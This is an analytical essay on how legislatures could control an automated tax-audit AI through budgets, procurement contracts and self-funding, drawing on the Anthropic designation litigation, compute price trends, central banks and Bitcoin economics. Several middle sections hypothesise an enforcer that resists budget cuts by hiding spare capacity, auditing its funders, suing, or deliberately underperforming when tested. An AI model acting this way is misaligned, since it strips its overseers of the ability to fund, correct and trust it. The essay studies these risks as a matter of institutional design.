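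The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had apparently not decided by the start of December.

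Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI elsewhere. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Hegseth's announcement. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department expected to have all its classified AI work on other companies' models by October. In resource dependence terms, the model was critical to the Pentagon and Anthropic had discretion over it, but the Pentagon had alternatives.

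The supplier may also have had less discretion than it seemed. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

Still, the switch took about seven months, even for a customer with a very large budget. Danny Werfel, who ran the IRS until 2025, noted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Anthropic Deadlock Demands Thorough Checks on AI Use* (2026) that the Pentagon had allowed some use beyond its original six-month deadline where national security required it. He warned that AI might be impossible to remove fully once it is embedded across government, including in tax enforcement. A supplier's threat to leave is therefore probably strongest in the first few months.

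### Steering a model through its training

The courts also had to decide what a model supplier can do after delivery. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the California judge, Rita Lin, found earlier in the case that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was inside the government's secure systems. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the delivered model.

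Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court's majority still saw a risk, finding it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

Whatever the legal merits, the majority was right that a supplier can steer a model through its training without keeping any access to it. If the tax-audit AI ran on a model that tended not to use certain bank records, some taxpayers would escape audits. The effect would be like a budget rider that no legislature had passed and that didn't expire at the end of the fiscal year. The agency could test the model on sample returns, but it would have to know what to look for. At the May hearing, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic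 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, appeals judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box."

The ruling may not apply well to a tax agency. When the same court refused in April to suspend the designation, it stressed its reluctance to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A tax agency couldn't make that argument, so its suppliers might do better in court.

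### Governing by contract

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, concludes that contracts are a poor way to govern military AI. They bind only the parties that sign them, and the government has unusual powers to change or end them. A contractor that objects usually has to keep working and seek compensation afterwards. One with the right to terminate can withdraw its technology, but only after the use it objected to has happened. Many of the AI deals also seem to use a flexible type of agreement outside the ordinary procurement rules, which gives each side only the protections it negotiated.

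OpenAI's deal bases its limits on surveillance and weapons on existing law, which the government interprets. Tillipman thinks the company's technical controls might protect more than the contract's wording does. OpenAI says it runs the models in the cloud and monitors their use itself, so it could block a forbidden use as it happens. But it isn't clear whether the controls or the contract would prevail if the controls blocked a lawful use.

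The agency that manages much of the government's civilian purchasing has drafted a clause that would forbid AI systems from refusing analyses because of a supplier's own policies. If the clause took effect, a model company could no longer openly restrict which audits the tax-audit AI carries out.

OpenAI's Pentagon terms rule out high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ordering someone to pay overdue taxes without any official's involvement would presumably count as one, so the same term in a tax contract would forbid an institution that works this way.

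### Suppliers that nobody elected

A supplier that could steer the tax-audit AI would answer to its shareholders, not to voters. Successors who exempt farms have to win a vote in Congress, or at least defend the exemption at the next election. If a model company exempted farms through the way it trained the AI, taxpayers might never find out.

Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, make this objection from the left. They argue that policy is moving into procurement, where the public has no say, and that a single company can now destabilise critical functions of government. They think it should worry people that Anthropic's resolve, rather than any law, kept the Pentagon from using Claude in autonomous weapons. The objection therefore applies even when one agrees with the supplier's refusal.

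Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar complaint for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He worries about the operational uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses, but he accepts that a company may decline the government's business altogether.

That concession seems right, and it suggests that steering is the real problem. A company that refuses to sell does so openly, and the government can look for another supplier. Punishing refusals also has a downside. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that AI companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

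The problem is worse when the supplier is foreign. The United States can refuse to buy from certain Chinese companies, as Congress required in a 2019 defence law, because it has suppliers of its own. A European tax agency that rented an American model on American chips would depend on companies its citizens can't easily regulate, and on export decisions by an American president they can't vote out.

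Goodwin and Salem want Congress to legislate on the most dangerous uses and, in the longer run, to pay for civil servants who can build the government's AI tools. If the tax agency built its own model, the AI companies would lose their hold over the tax-audit AI. Congress would gain some control, because it would vote on the engineers' salaries every year.

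## The case that budget control fails against a capable enforcer

Congress can control a tax-audit AI by voting on its engineers' salaries only if Congress might refuse to pay them and the refusal would matter. Both conditions are doubtful when the enforcer is good at its job. The funder may need the enforcer too much to cut it off, and losing funding may not deter a machine. The funder may also not know how much money the enforcer needs, and that amount may shrink every year.

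### Would the funder carry out the threat?

Suppose the successors tell the tax-audit AI to leave farms alone or lose its computing budget. The AI might obey, it might keep auditing farms with its budget intact, or the successors might cut its budget. They must prefer obedience to no change, or they wouldn't have made the demand, so the outcome depends on where they rank cutting the budget.

| The funder's ranking, best first | What the threat is worth |
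| --- | --- |
| Obeys, starved, unchanged | Believable: he would cut after a refusal and keep paying after obedience |
| Obeys, unchanged, starved | A bluff: after a refusal he pays anyway |
| Starved, obeys, unchanged | Useless: he cuts whatever the enforcer does, so obeying gains it nothing |

Suppose the AI auditor costs $200 million a year and brings in $3 billion, and exempting farms is worth $100 million to the successors in votes and donations. If the auditor refuses to exempt farms, the successors can defund it and lose a net $2.8 billion a year, or they can accept the farm audits. They will probably accept the audits. A party that won an election by promising to abolish the auditor would rank these options differently.

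The constitution determines how many people need the right ranking. Under annual appropriations, one chamber of Congress is enough, so the test is easier to pass in the United States than in an autocracy, where only one person's ranking counts.

A funder who would never shut the enforcer down might still cut its budget by 5 percent. If he set the budget sensibly, the last few audits it pays for are barely worth their cost, so he loses little by giving them up. But a 5 percent cut is also only a small punishment for the enforcer.

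Bluffs can work too, because the enforcer can't be sure of the funder's ranking. Suppose the enforcer would lose 3 percent of its audits by exempting farms and all of them for a year if its funding were cut off. If it were built to complete as many audits as possible, it would give in whenever it put the chance of a cut-off above 3 percent. The founders could anticipate this and the demands that would follow, and build an enforcer that ignores threats. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the ability to give AI systems arbitrary goals could solve commitment problems, for example by letting rival groups jointly build a system that holds them all to a compromise. The same ability would let founders commit their enforcer to never bargaining. A funder who knew this would have no reason to threaten, and would choose between funding the enforcer unchanged and cutting off its funding.

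The argument is strongest for a regime that depends on its enforcer to survive. Suppose an autocracy has automated its security service, and the founder's rules require the system to arrest corrupt officials, whoever they are. The founder dies, and his successor wants the system to leave his brother alone.

The founder had a good reason to automate. Many states have fallen because the army or the security forces launched a coup or let one succeed, and *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a regime could remove this danger by replacing them with AI systems aligned with its goals. But the successor has no other force to protect him. If he stops paying for computing, protesters or a rival could remove him within weeks, so he would rather lose his brother than take that risk. He also can't cut off the system's computing once to make his next threat more believable, because he would lose power before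 he could make it.

The three outcomes leave out replacement. A ruler who depends on human police can promote a deputy over the commander's head, and many rulers have kept rival security forces so that no single one could extort them. The successor could likewise buy a second enforcer. But the Pentagon needed about seven months to move its classified work off Claude, and kept Claude running meanwhile. The successor would also have to keep the old enforcer running during the switch, and it might treat the new one as a breach of the founder's rules. The credibility argument therefore works best against a regime with only one enforcer, and founders who understood this would try to ban a second.

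### Does the enforcer mind?

Budget threats work on human agencies because officials want money, staff and careers, which is why the theory of legislative dominance predicts that they will obey before anybody punishes them. An AI need not want money, staff or a career. Its builders could design the tax-audit AI to apply the law to the return in front of it and to have no preference about whether anyone audits next year's returns.

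Threatening to cut an enforcer's budget doesn't work if the enforcer places no value on the audits it would lose. Rationing it is easy, however. If Congress halves its chip-hours, it does less work and doesn't resist. Successors who simply want fewer audits can get them this way, but those who want to exempt farms and keep the other audits gain nothing by threatening the enforcer and have to use a rider or a filter instead.

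The founders may want a more ambitious enforcer, one whose goal is for the tax law to still apply in thirty years. Losing its budget would mean losing enforcement, so threats to cut the budget can influence it. But the same goal gives it a reason to protect its resources. It could sign long contracts, prioritize popular and profitable audits, keep spare capacity off the books, or audit the appropriations chairman. That audit might be legal, since the founding statute covers everyone.

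A capable enforcer might resist budget control through ordinary legal means. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use contracts and courts on their own initiative. In his example, a start-up's agents buy market data under a contract and might sue if the seller didn't deliver. An enforcer with that freedom might go to court if the budget office withheld its money. AI agents currently have no legal personality, so the tax agency would have to bring the case.

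Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of a paper on how today's choices could persist, describes how to build such an enforcer. Its founders would give an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution, empower it to do so, store copies in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that newer versions hadn't drifted. Stored copies protect against fire and sabotage, but they can't enforce anything unless someone pays to run them, so whoever empowers the system also has to settle who pays for it.

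A funder can threaten only an enforcer that has something to lose, but such an enforcer has some reason to put it out of the funder's reach. Founders might compromise by building an enforcer that cares only about this year's audits, which would respond to threats without planning decades ahead. But it's doubtful that anyone could reliably give an enforcer such a precise goal today. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling other people.

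### Does the funder know what he is buying?

Even a funder who makes credible threats has to know how much to cut. William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the Defense Department, argued in 1971 that funders usually don't. An agency is typically the only seller of its service and knows what the service costs. The legislature doesn't know the cost, but its wishes are fairly public. So the agency can offer a set amount of work for a set budget that the legislature finds barely better than nothing.

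The tax-audit AI uses 20 chip-hours per audit, which costs $40 at $2 an hour. Suppose the first audit is worth $70 to the legislature, and the value of one more audit falls by $6 with every million already done. A legislature that knew these figures would stop at five million audits, where one more is worth exactly $40. It would pay $200 million for work worth $275 million. An agency that hid its costs could instead offer ten million audits for $400 million, take it or leave it. Those audits would be worth exactly $400 million, so the legislature would gain nothing from the agency, which would be twice the size an informed legislature would choose.

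Critics thought Niskanen's model made legislatures too passive. Gary Miller and Terry Moe pointed out in 1983 that a legislature can hide what it would pay and make the agency quote a price first. Niskanen later revised his claim that agencies seek the largest budget, arguing instead that they seek the largest surplus over the minimum cost of the work. The later version suits an automated enforcer better, because an enforcer that wanted to protect its supplies would want that surplus.

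Metered compute weakens the argument, because the legislature can see that an audit used 20 chip-hours. But it can't see from the meter whether ten would have been enough. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested AI coding agents on five software tasks at different levels of reasoning effort. More effort used more output tokens, the units of text in which providers bill, yet on four of the five tasks the success rate was at or near its ceiling almost throughout. The exception was on one of those four, where an agent given only the raw description of the bug succeeded 47 percent of the time at low effort and 99 percent at high effort. A funder couldn't have told from the bill which extra effort was wasted and which doubled the success rate.

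A budget's effect also depends on whether it caps tokens or cost. In the same experiments, output made up about 3 percent of the tokens but at least half of the cost at one model's list prices. A committee that capped total tokens would mostly limit the cheaper input tokens.

Funders of an AI can, however, rerun ten thousand closed cases with half the compute and compare the verdicts. A legislature cannot run the same test on human auditors with half the staff, because they would remember their earlier answers. Rival suppliers could also bid for the work, and competition between agencies was one of Niskanen's own remedies.

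The rerun shows whether the verdicts changed, but somebody still has to know which verdicts were right. It also relies on the enforcer trying equally hard at both budget settings. An indifferent enforcer probably would, but one that wanted to keep its budget could deliberately do badly at the lower setting if it recognised the test. Metering and reruns therefore mostly answer Niskanen's argument for an indifferent enforcer, and much less so for one protecting its budget.

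### The price of a fixed level of performance

Even if the funder knows all this and halves the budget, the effect may not last, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly. Estimates of how quickly differ greatly.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used past prices to calculate the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gave roughly the same range in February 2026 in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* In September, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of the same institute put the fall at 47 percent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. In their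 most striking example, described in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a model from OpenAI's o3 series reached a given score on graduate-level science questions for $0.30 a question in the first half of 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. His index of the price per token, built from 21,024 list prices and adjusted for model capability, fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 percent. Half of the decline came in two months, when strong, cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. His data don't establish any fall in the price per completed task.

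The source of the savings also matters for an enforcer cut off from new hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses Gundlach and colleagues' work to split the decline into about 1.3-fold a year from better chips and 3.2-fold a year from better software, though the software figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.8.

The table applies these rates to the tax-audit AI's $200 million computing bill. It generously assumes that each rate lasts and that auditing gets cheaper as fast as the services these researchers priced.

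| Estimate | Yearly fall | Cost of the same five million audits after three years | Time to make up for a halved budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emberson and Roodman | 13-fold | $91,000 | 3 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | $200,000 to $1.6 million | 4 to 5 months |
| Better software only | 3.2-fold | $6 million | 7 months |
| Zhu | 40 percent | $43 million | 16 months |
| Better chips only | 1.3-fold | $91 million | 2.6 years |

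The estimates measure different things. Emberson and Roodman follow whichever model is cheapest at each moment, which fits a buyer who switches constantly. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. He also tracked the cheapest capable models, whose price per token fell by only 37 or 57 percent a year, depending on the capability he required. Emberson and Roodman count the tokens a task takes as well as the price per token, so Zhu's figures don't refute theirs. Zhu acknowledges that his data on completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options, too few to test their result.

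A tax agency would probably see a rate closer to Zhu's. It rents models under contracts, and it ought to test a new model thoroughly before using it to judge anyone. The founders also have a reason to avoid switching, because each new model may apply the same statute a little differently. An enforcer that changed models every quarter would be cheap to run, but after ten years it might no longer be applying the founders' rule.

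There are other reasons for caution about the faster figures. Developers may train models specifically for the popular tests. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that providers with spare capacity have been selling tokens below cost to win customers, in which case prices could rise again. Emberson and Roodman also found that the decline slows over time. The cost of a given level of performance falls 66 percent a quarter when that level is new (about 75-fold a year) and 32 percent a quarter two years later (under fivefold a year).

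Still, even at Zhu's rate, a funder would have to cut the computing budget by 40 percent every year just to hold the enforcer to the same amount of work. But bank records, courts and the people who answer letters don't get cheaper the way computing does.

### Evaders buy cheaper AI too

A fixed level of performance is enough only if cheating doesn't become more sophisticated. Tax evaders can also use better AI, to invent plausible invoices or route income through shell companies. If the enforcer has to keep up with them, it needs the latest models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best models on their tests rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year. At threefold, the $200 million bill becomes $5.4 billion after three years. At eighteenfold, it passes $1 trillion, so that rate clearly can't last.

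Epoch AI and the philosopher Toby Ord disagree about a similar question. Ord argues that recent progress comes largely from letting models reason for longer, which, unlike training, must be paid for on every use. Epoch AI replies that the burden is temporary. In its example, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it might cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI's reply seems right for an enforcer dealing with old tricks, but Ord's point matters more for one that must catch new tricks the year they appear, because it always pays before the price has dropped.

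On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog electronic circuits, models can now reliably answer nearly two-thirds of the questions for about a cent each, and spending more helps only on the rest. A score of about 88 percent on the full set costs under $3, about 95 percent costs $8, and the last 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20. If tax returns are similar, an enforcer's small budget would be enough for most of them and far too small for the hardest.

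Most evaders also can't afford to compete with the enforcer on AI. Someone hiding $10,000 of tax won't spend $20,000 on AI to do it. The enforcer can catch a lot of cheating just by comparing records, because even a convincing fake invoice doesn't change what the bank reported. Only very rich people and large companies can outspend the enforcer, so a severe budget cut would probably weaken enforcement against them but not against wage earners.

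*AGI and Lock-in* raises the same difficulty more generally. An AI watching a more capable AI may not understand what the other one is doing, so a ruling institution might have to keep its own AI at the cutting edge, possibly by prohibiting better ones. A tax agency has no power to stop taxpayers from buying a better model than its own.

### An enforcer with no outside funder

In the most extreme version of the case, there is no funder. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define artificial general intelligence in *AGI and Lock-in* as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution based on such AI and gave it the power to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is feasible and mostly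 leave aside how likely it is.

The argument makes three assumptions about the institution. First, it has uncontested military and economic dominance, so no outsider is rich enough to bargain with it or strong enough to seize its power stations. Second, it can produce any number of reliably aligned AI workers to do everything it needs, including producing its energy and materials, so it doesn't depend on outside suppliers. Third, it tries to survive and keep its power for as long as possible, which gives it a motive to resist budget control that an indifferent enforcer lacks.

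An enforcer that has both dominance and the workers has no outside funder, but the founders give it that dominance at the start. The argument doesn't show that an enforcer funded by an annual grant could become dominant. The tax-audit AI is far from dominant, since it serves one country, buys chips that other companies make, and depends on banks for its records.

The institution might not need to make everything itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that many redundant services, unlikely to fail at the same time, could provide some of the essentials. Redundancy works well against accidents but less well against a government, which can order every supplier to stop on the same day. Relying on outside suppliers therefore also requires that no government be strong enough to give that order.

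They also argue that cheap computing would let the institution afford to watch everyone. They note that in 2022, $10 an hour could rent chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain, or more. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output. They expect cheaper chips and AI-driven growth to close the gap. That seems plausible over decades, but no institution could have paid for it in 2022.

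They also think an institution wouldn't have to be this stable at first. Its founders might pay for enough stability to last a few decades, then add more as the technology improved. During those decades it would still buy chips and power from outsiders, and a funder who really preferred an underfunded enforcer to an unchanged one could still refuse to pay. A refusal to pay would matter less with each input the institution learned to produce for itself, so a successor who objected to its rules would do better to stop paying in the first decade than in the fifth.

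## The case that an enforcer with its own income escapes outside control

Refusing to pay can control an enforcer only if its money depends on someone who can refuse. Founders can try to remove that dependence through self-funding, which gives the enforcer an income it never has to request, such as interest on a fund or a charge on every tax return.

Supporters and opponents of self-funding mostly agree that it protects an enforcer from budget pressure. Supporters think the tax-audit AI should be able to audit the president's donors without depending on his budget office for next year's chips. Opponents think the same protection leaves voters without a remedy, because a newly elected legislature would have no budget to withhold. Critics of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money through the US central bank, have made that complaint for years.

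Both sides probably overstate how much self-funding protects an enforcer from outside control. With annual appropriations, one chamber can cut off the enforcer's funding by doing nothing, whereas a permanent income continues through a deadlock until a new law ends it. The legislature can still pass that law, but the enforcer's opponents need the same votes as for repealing its statute.

### Five sources of income

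The table applies five sources of income to the tax-audit AI and its $200 million computing bill.

| Income | For the tax-audit AI | Who can change it | Who can freeze it | Who can refuse to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endowment | A lump sum at the founding | The legislature | Whoever holds the account, or a court | Nobody, once the founders have paid |
| Earnings on assets | Interest on $5 billion of bonds at 4 percent | The legislature; interest rates also move | The same, and foreign governments for assets abroad | The borrower, by defaulting |
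| User fees | About $1.25 on each of 160 million returns | The legislature | The agency that collects them | Users who can go elsewhere |
| Penalties | A share of what its audits bring in | The legislature and the courts | Courts, during appeals | Anyone who obeys the law, or hides well |
| Newly issued money | A right to create currency | Whoever controls the issuing rule | Banks and exchanges that hold it | Anyone who won't accept it |

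An endowment of $500 million could pay for the enforcer's computing forever if the cost of computing fell by 40 percent a year, the average rate in Zhu's price index. The same five million audits would cost $200 million in the first year, $120 million in the second and $72 million in the third, and the total would never exceed $500 million, or two and a half times the first year's cost. But if prices stopped falling, as they did in that index in early 2026, the money would run out in two and a half years.

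Whoever has custody of invested money can block the owner's access to it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which Russia had built up partly as protection against outside pressure.

Fees give some control to the people who pay them, especially if they can choose their enforcer. In 2007 Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, switched its federal banking regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Washington Mutual, a savings bank that supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue, failed in 2008, and Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the office. Taxpayers can't usually switch tax collectors, so a fee on tax returns would be safer from this kind of pressure. Income from penalties has a different weakness, because it gives the enforcer a reason to find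 breaches.

### Central banks

Central banks are the established example of an institution that funds itself. A central bank creates money, buys bonds with it, covers its costs from the interest and usually gives the rest to the government. The US Federal Reserve sent the Treasury about $109 billion for 2021. In 2023 it lost about $114 billion because it was paying banks more interest than its bonds earned. Most agencies would have had to ask Congress for money, but the Federal Reserve recorded the loss as a claim on its own future profits and kept operating.

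The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott supplied the main argument for this independence in 1977. A government promises low inflation, and firms and workers agree on wages expecting steady prices. The government can then create extra money, which briefly raises employment. People learn to expect this and demand higher wages in advance, so the country ends up with high inflation and no more jobs than before. Giving control over money creation to a body that the government can't pressure makes the promise believable. A government that set the central bank's budget could pressure it, which is why the treaty behind the European Central Bank makes it independent "in the management of its finances" as well as in its decisions.

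Tax enforcement has a similar problem. A government wants taxpayers to expect audits when they file, but afterwards it may want to spare its friends.

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries from the 1950s to the 1980s and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. The economist Adam Posen objected that a strong financial industry might produce both the low inflation and the independence. The correlation is also with independence in general, so it provides little evidence of how much the banks' separate income contributed.

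Governments have kept other ways to influence central banks. In 2015 Congress capped the surplus that the Federal Reserve's regional banks could hold at $10 billion and spent the excess, about $19 billion, on roads. Presidents have also tried to remove central bank governors, without involving the bank's budget. Turkey's president dismissed three between 2019 and 2021, and President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in August 2025.

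The comparison with central banks weakens the case for a self-funded enforcer. Central banks keep their income, but politicians choose the people who run them, and those people serve fixed terms. An automated enforcer has no governor to replace when a term ends. If its founders also gave it an income and fixed its rules, they would remove the controls that make central bank independence tolerable in a democracy. Voters can also compare a central bank's results with a published inflation target, but they could not use any single number to judge whether five million audits were fair.

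### How Bitcoin pays for its own compute

Bitcoin, the digital currency that a programmer using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched in 2009, is the nearest thing to an automated enforcer with its own income. It contains no AI, and its rules are arithmetic ones that require no judgment, such as a ban on spending the same coin twice and a limit of 21 million coins. But it has enforced them for more than 17 years without an office or a budget vote.

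Two groups enforce Bitcoin's rules. Miners own specialised computers that compete to solve a puzzle, and roughly every ten minutes a winner adds a block of transactions to the public record. Nodes are ordinary computers, many run by volunteers, that check each block against the rules. *A model for Bitcoin’s security* explains that miners can't give themselves extra coins, because nodes automatically reject any block that breaks the rules.

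Bitcoin's software creates new coins for the miner who adds a block. This block reward began at 50 coins and halves every 210,000 blocks, about every four years. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) reports that the reward has been 3.125 coins since April 2024 and will reach zero around 2140. Miners also keep the fees that users attach to their transactions, and the design relies on fees to replace the reward.

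Transaction fees have so far not replaced the new coins that Bitcoin miners earn. Fees fell from 6.7 percent of block rewards in May 2024 to under 1 percent in June 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Transaction Fees Drop Below 1% of Block Rewards* (2025). In November 2025 miners earned about $45 million a day in new coins and $300,000 in fees, according to The Block's *Bitcoin miner fees fall to 12-month low* (2025). Fees would have to rise 150-fold to replace the new coins. *Addressing the Diminishing Block Subsidy* (2026), a post on a developers' forum, notes that periods of high fees have been short and volatile.

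Bitcoin's income can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. The software creates about 450 coins a day. In late November 2026 a coin sold for around $58,100, so the daily reward was worth about $26 million, over 40 percent less than a year earlier. *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), a German market report, states that the network's computing power was 8 percent lower than the previous year and the price was about a quarter below the estimated average cost of mining a coin. Some of the electricity is going to AI. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* reports that Core Scientific, a large American miner, plans to stop mining Bitcoin by the end of 2026 and rent its sites to AI companies.

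The network survives these cuts because the software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle every 2,016 blocks. When miners leave, the puzzle gets easier and blocks soon arrive every ten minutes again, but attacking the system costs less. The tax-audit AI would show the same pattern if it kept up its five million audits by using less compute on each.

### A system that lives on fees alone

Even if fees were high enough, they might fail to secure the network because of their timing, as Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues (2016) showed in *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward*. A block reward is the same size whenever a miner wins it, but fees accumulate while users wait, and each new block collects them.

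Suppose a miner has just taken 100 coins in fees, and another 5 have arrived since. The next miner is meant to build on that block and collect the 5. She could instead build a rival block from the same starting point, where all 105 coins would be available to her, and take 55 while leaving 50 for whoever builds on her block. A third miner who cares only about money would build on hers, because it leaves 50 coins to collect and the original leaves only 5. Carlsten and colleagues call this undercutting. Once some miners favour whichever block leaves them the most, others can profit by undercutting, and their blocks can be undercut in turn.

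In some of their simulations, the undercutting grew steadily more aggressive. When they allowed a wider set of strategies, they proved that a stable outcome exists, but in it miners leave out some waiting transactions and the backlog grows without limit.

They also described a mining gap. Just after a block appears, there are no fees left to win, but electricity costs the same. If running the whole network for ten minutes costs 30 percent of the fees that arrive in that time, mining loses money for about the first three minutes after each block. Miners who could switch off would do so, and an attacker would face less competition.

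*Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024) criticises the model for assuming that every block has room for all waiting transactions. Carlsten and colleagues had conceded that full blocks would weaken the effect, because some fees would always be left over, but they thought it would persist in a milder form. They advised designers of new currencies to keep creating coins forever and accept the inflation.

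*Bitcoin After Block Rewards* (Lee, 2026) tests 100,001 blocks from before and after the 2024 halving for signs of misbehaviour. Lee compared what each miner earned with what the publicly visible transactions should have paid, since a mismatch can indicate a private deal. Mismatches rose at times, but the halving caused no lasting increase. This is a fairly weak test of a fee-only system, because new coins still made up nearly all of the miners' income after the halving.

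Lee also calculated that a private gain of 0.17 percent of a block's total reward would tempt a miner to hold the block back. Publishing one second late raises the risk of losing the block by about that much, since a rival block appears every 600 seconds on average. The percentage doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, but at November 2026 prices the gain needed is roughly $310 with the block reward and $3 from mid-2025 fees alone.

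In Lee's simulation of a fee-only system, miners deviated in over 70 percent of blocks. A minimum fee, together with a price that rose when blocks were full, kept the share below 50 percent, the level at which the system is no longer guaranteed to be secure. The 70 percent partly reflects Lee's choice to set the private gain at exactly the size that makes cheating profitable. A minimum fee would help only if users paid it instead of leaving, and Bitcoin's users would first have to accept the rule.

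The economist Eric Budish thinks the expense is a problem whatever the source of the income. The core of the argument of Budish (2025), in *Trust at Scale*, is three short equations:

1. Miners join until they make no profit, so the cost of all the computing used on a block equals the reward for the block.
2. An attacker with more computing power than the honest miners can rewrite recent transactions. To deter him, the cost of matching the miners for as long as the attack takes must exceed what he would gain.
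3. The reward per block, multiplied by the number of blocks that the attack lasts, must therefore exceed the attacker's gain.

At $45 million a day, a one-day attack would cost about $45 million, so the system would be safe only from attackers who stood to gain less than that. Protecting it from someone who could gain $4.5 billion would take $4.5 billion a day, or $1.6 trillion a year, because the network has to pay for protection continuously even though an attacker needs to succeed only once.

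Bitcoin is worth far more than the daily reward to miners, and nobody has attacked it this way. *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (Budish, 2019) attributes this mainly to the miners' machines, which are useless for anything else. An attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would make both the coins and the machines worthless, which deters thieves but not a government that wants to destroy Bitcoin.

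A tax-audit AI with its own income wouldn't have to buy this kind of security, because police guard its data centre and courts punish anyone who tampers with it. But the police and courts work for the state, so the AI would still depend on the state for protection even if it no longer needed state funding.

### When the owners of the compute lost

Miners own nearly all of Bitcoin's computing power, but that does not necessarily give them control of its rules. In 2017 they tried to change the limit on block size, which made transactions slow and expensive and which users had argued about for years. That May, a group of companies and miners signed the New York Agreement, a plan to adopt a technical upgrade called SegWit and then double the block size limit. They named the plan SegWit2x. The signatories claimed about 83 percent of all mining power, according to Blockchain Intelligence Group.

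SegWit took effect in August. Most developers and many people who ran nodes opposed the second step, the move to larger blocks, because they thought it was risky and gave miners and exchanges too much power. Nodes that kept the old software would reject the larger blocks, so the network would split into two currencies. On 8 November, about a week before the change, the organisers called it off. Belshe (2017) wrote for them in *Segwit2x Final Steps* that keeping the community together mattered more than larger blocks. Fortune (2017) reported that futures contracts in the proposed currency, which had traded well below Bitcoin's price, then collapsed. Anyone who wanted to go ahead could still use the software, but few miners, if any, did (Bitcoin Magazine found no SegWit2x blocks).

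Declaring the 83 percent support had cost the miners nothing, because a miner signals support by adding a short text to a block. Mining on the new chain would have meant paying for electricity in dollars and earning a coin that few people wanted. The miners owned the compute, but the value of their income depended on other people, who preferred the old rule.

The miners still had some power because they could leave, and a large enough departure would have made Bitcoin slower and easier to attack. Many who had backed SegWit2x seem to have moved their machines to Bitcoin Cash, a rival with larger blocks, whose computing power briefly passed Bitcoin's that month, according to Fortune. The organisers gave up beforehand, so nobody knows what would have happened if the miners had gone ahead with the split.

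In August 2026 a group of node operators tried the reverse. Their software began rejecting any block that didn't signal support for BIP-110, a proposal to restrict the storage of images and other non-financial data in Bitcoin's blocks for a year. Only 2.53 percent of blocks had signalled support in the previous two weeks (The Block, *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead*, 2026). The breakaway chain produced two blocks. Three days later the main chain was more than 400 blocks ahead (b10c, *BIP-110 monitoring stream*, 2026), and the group's only miner had quit.

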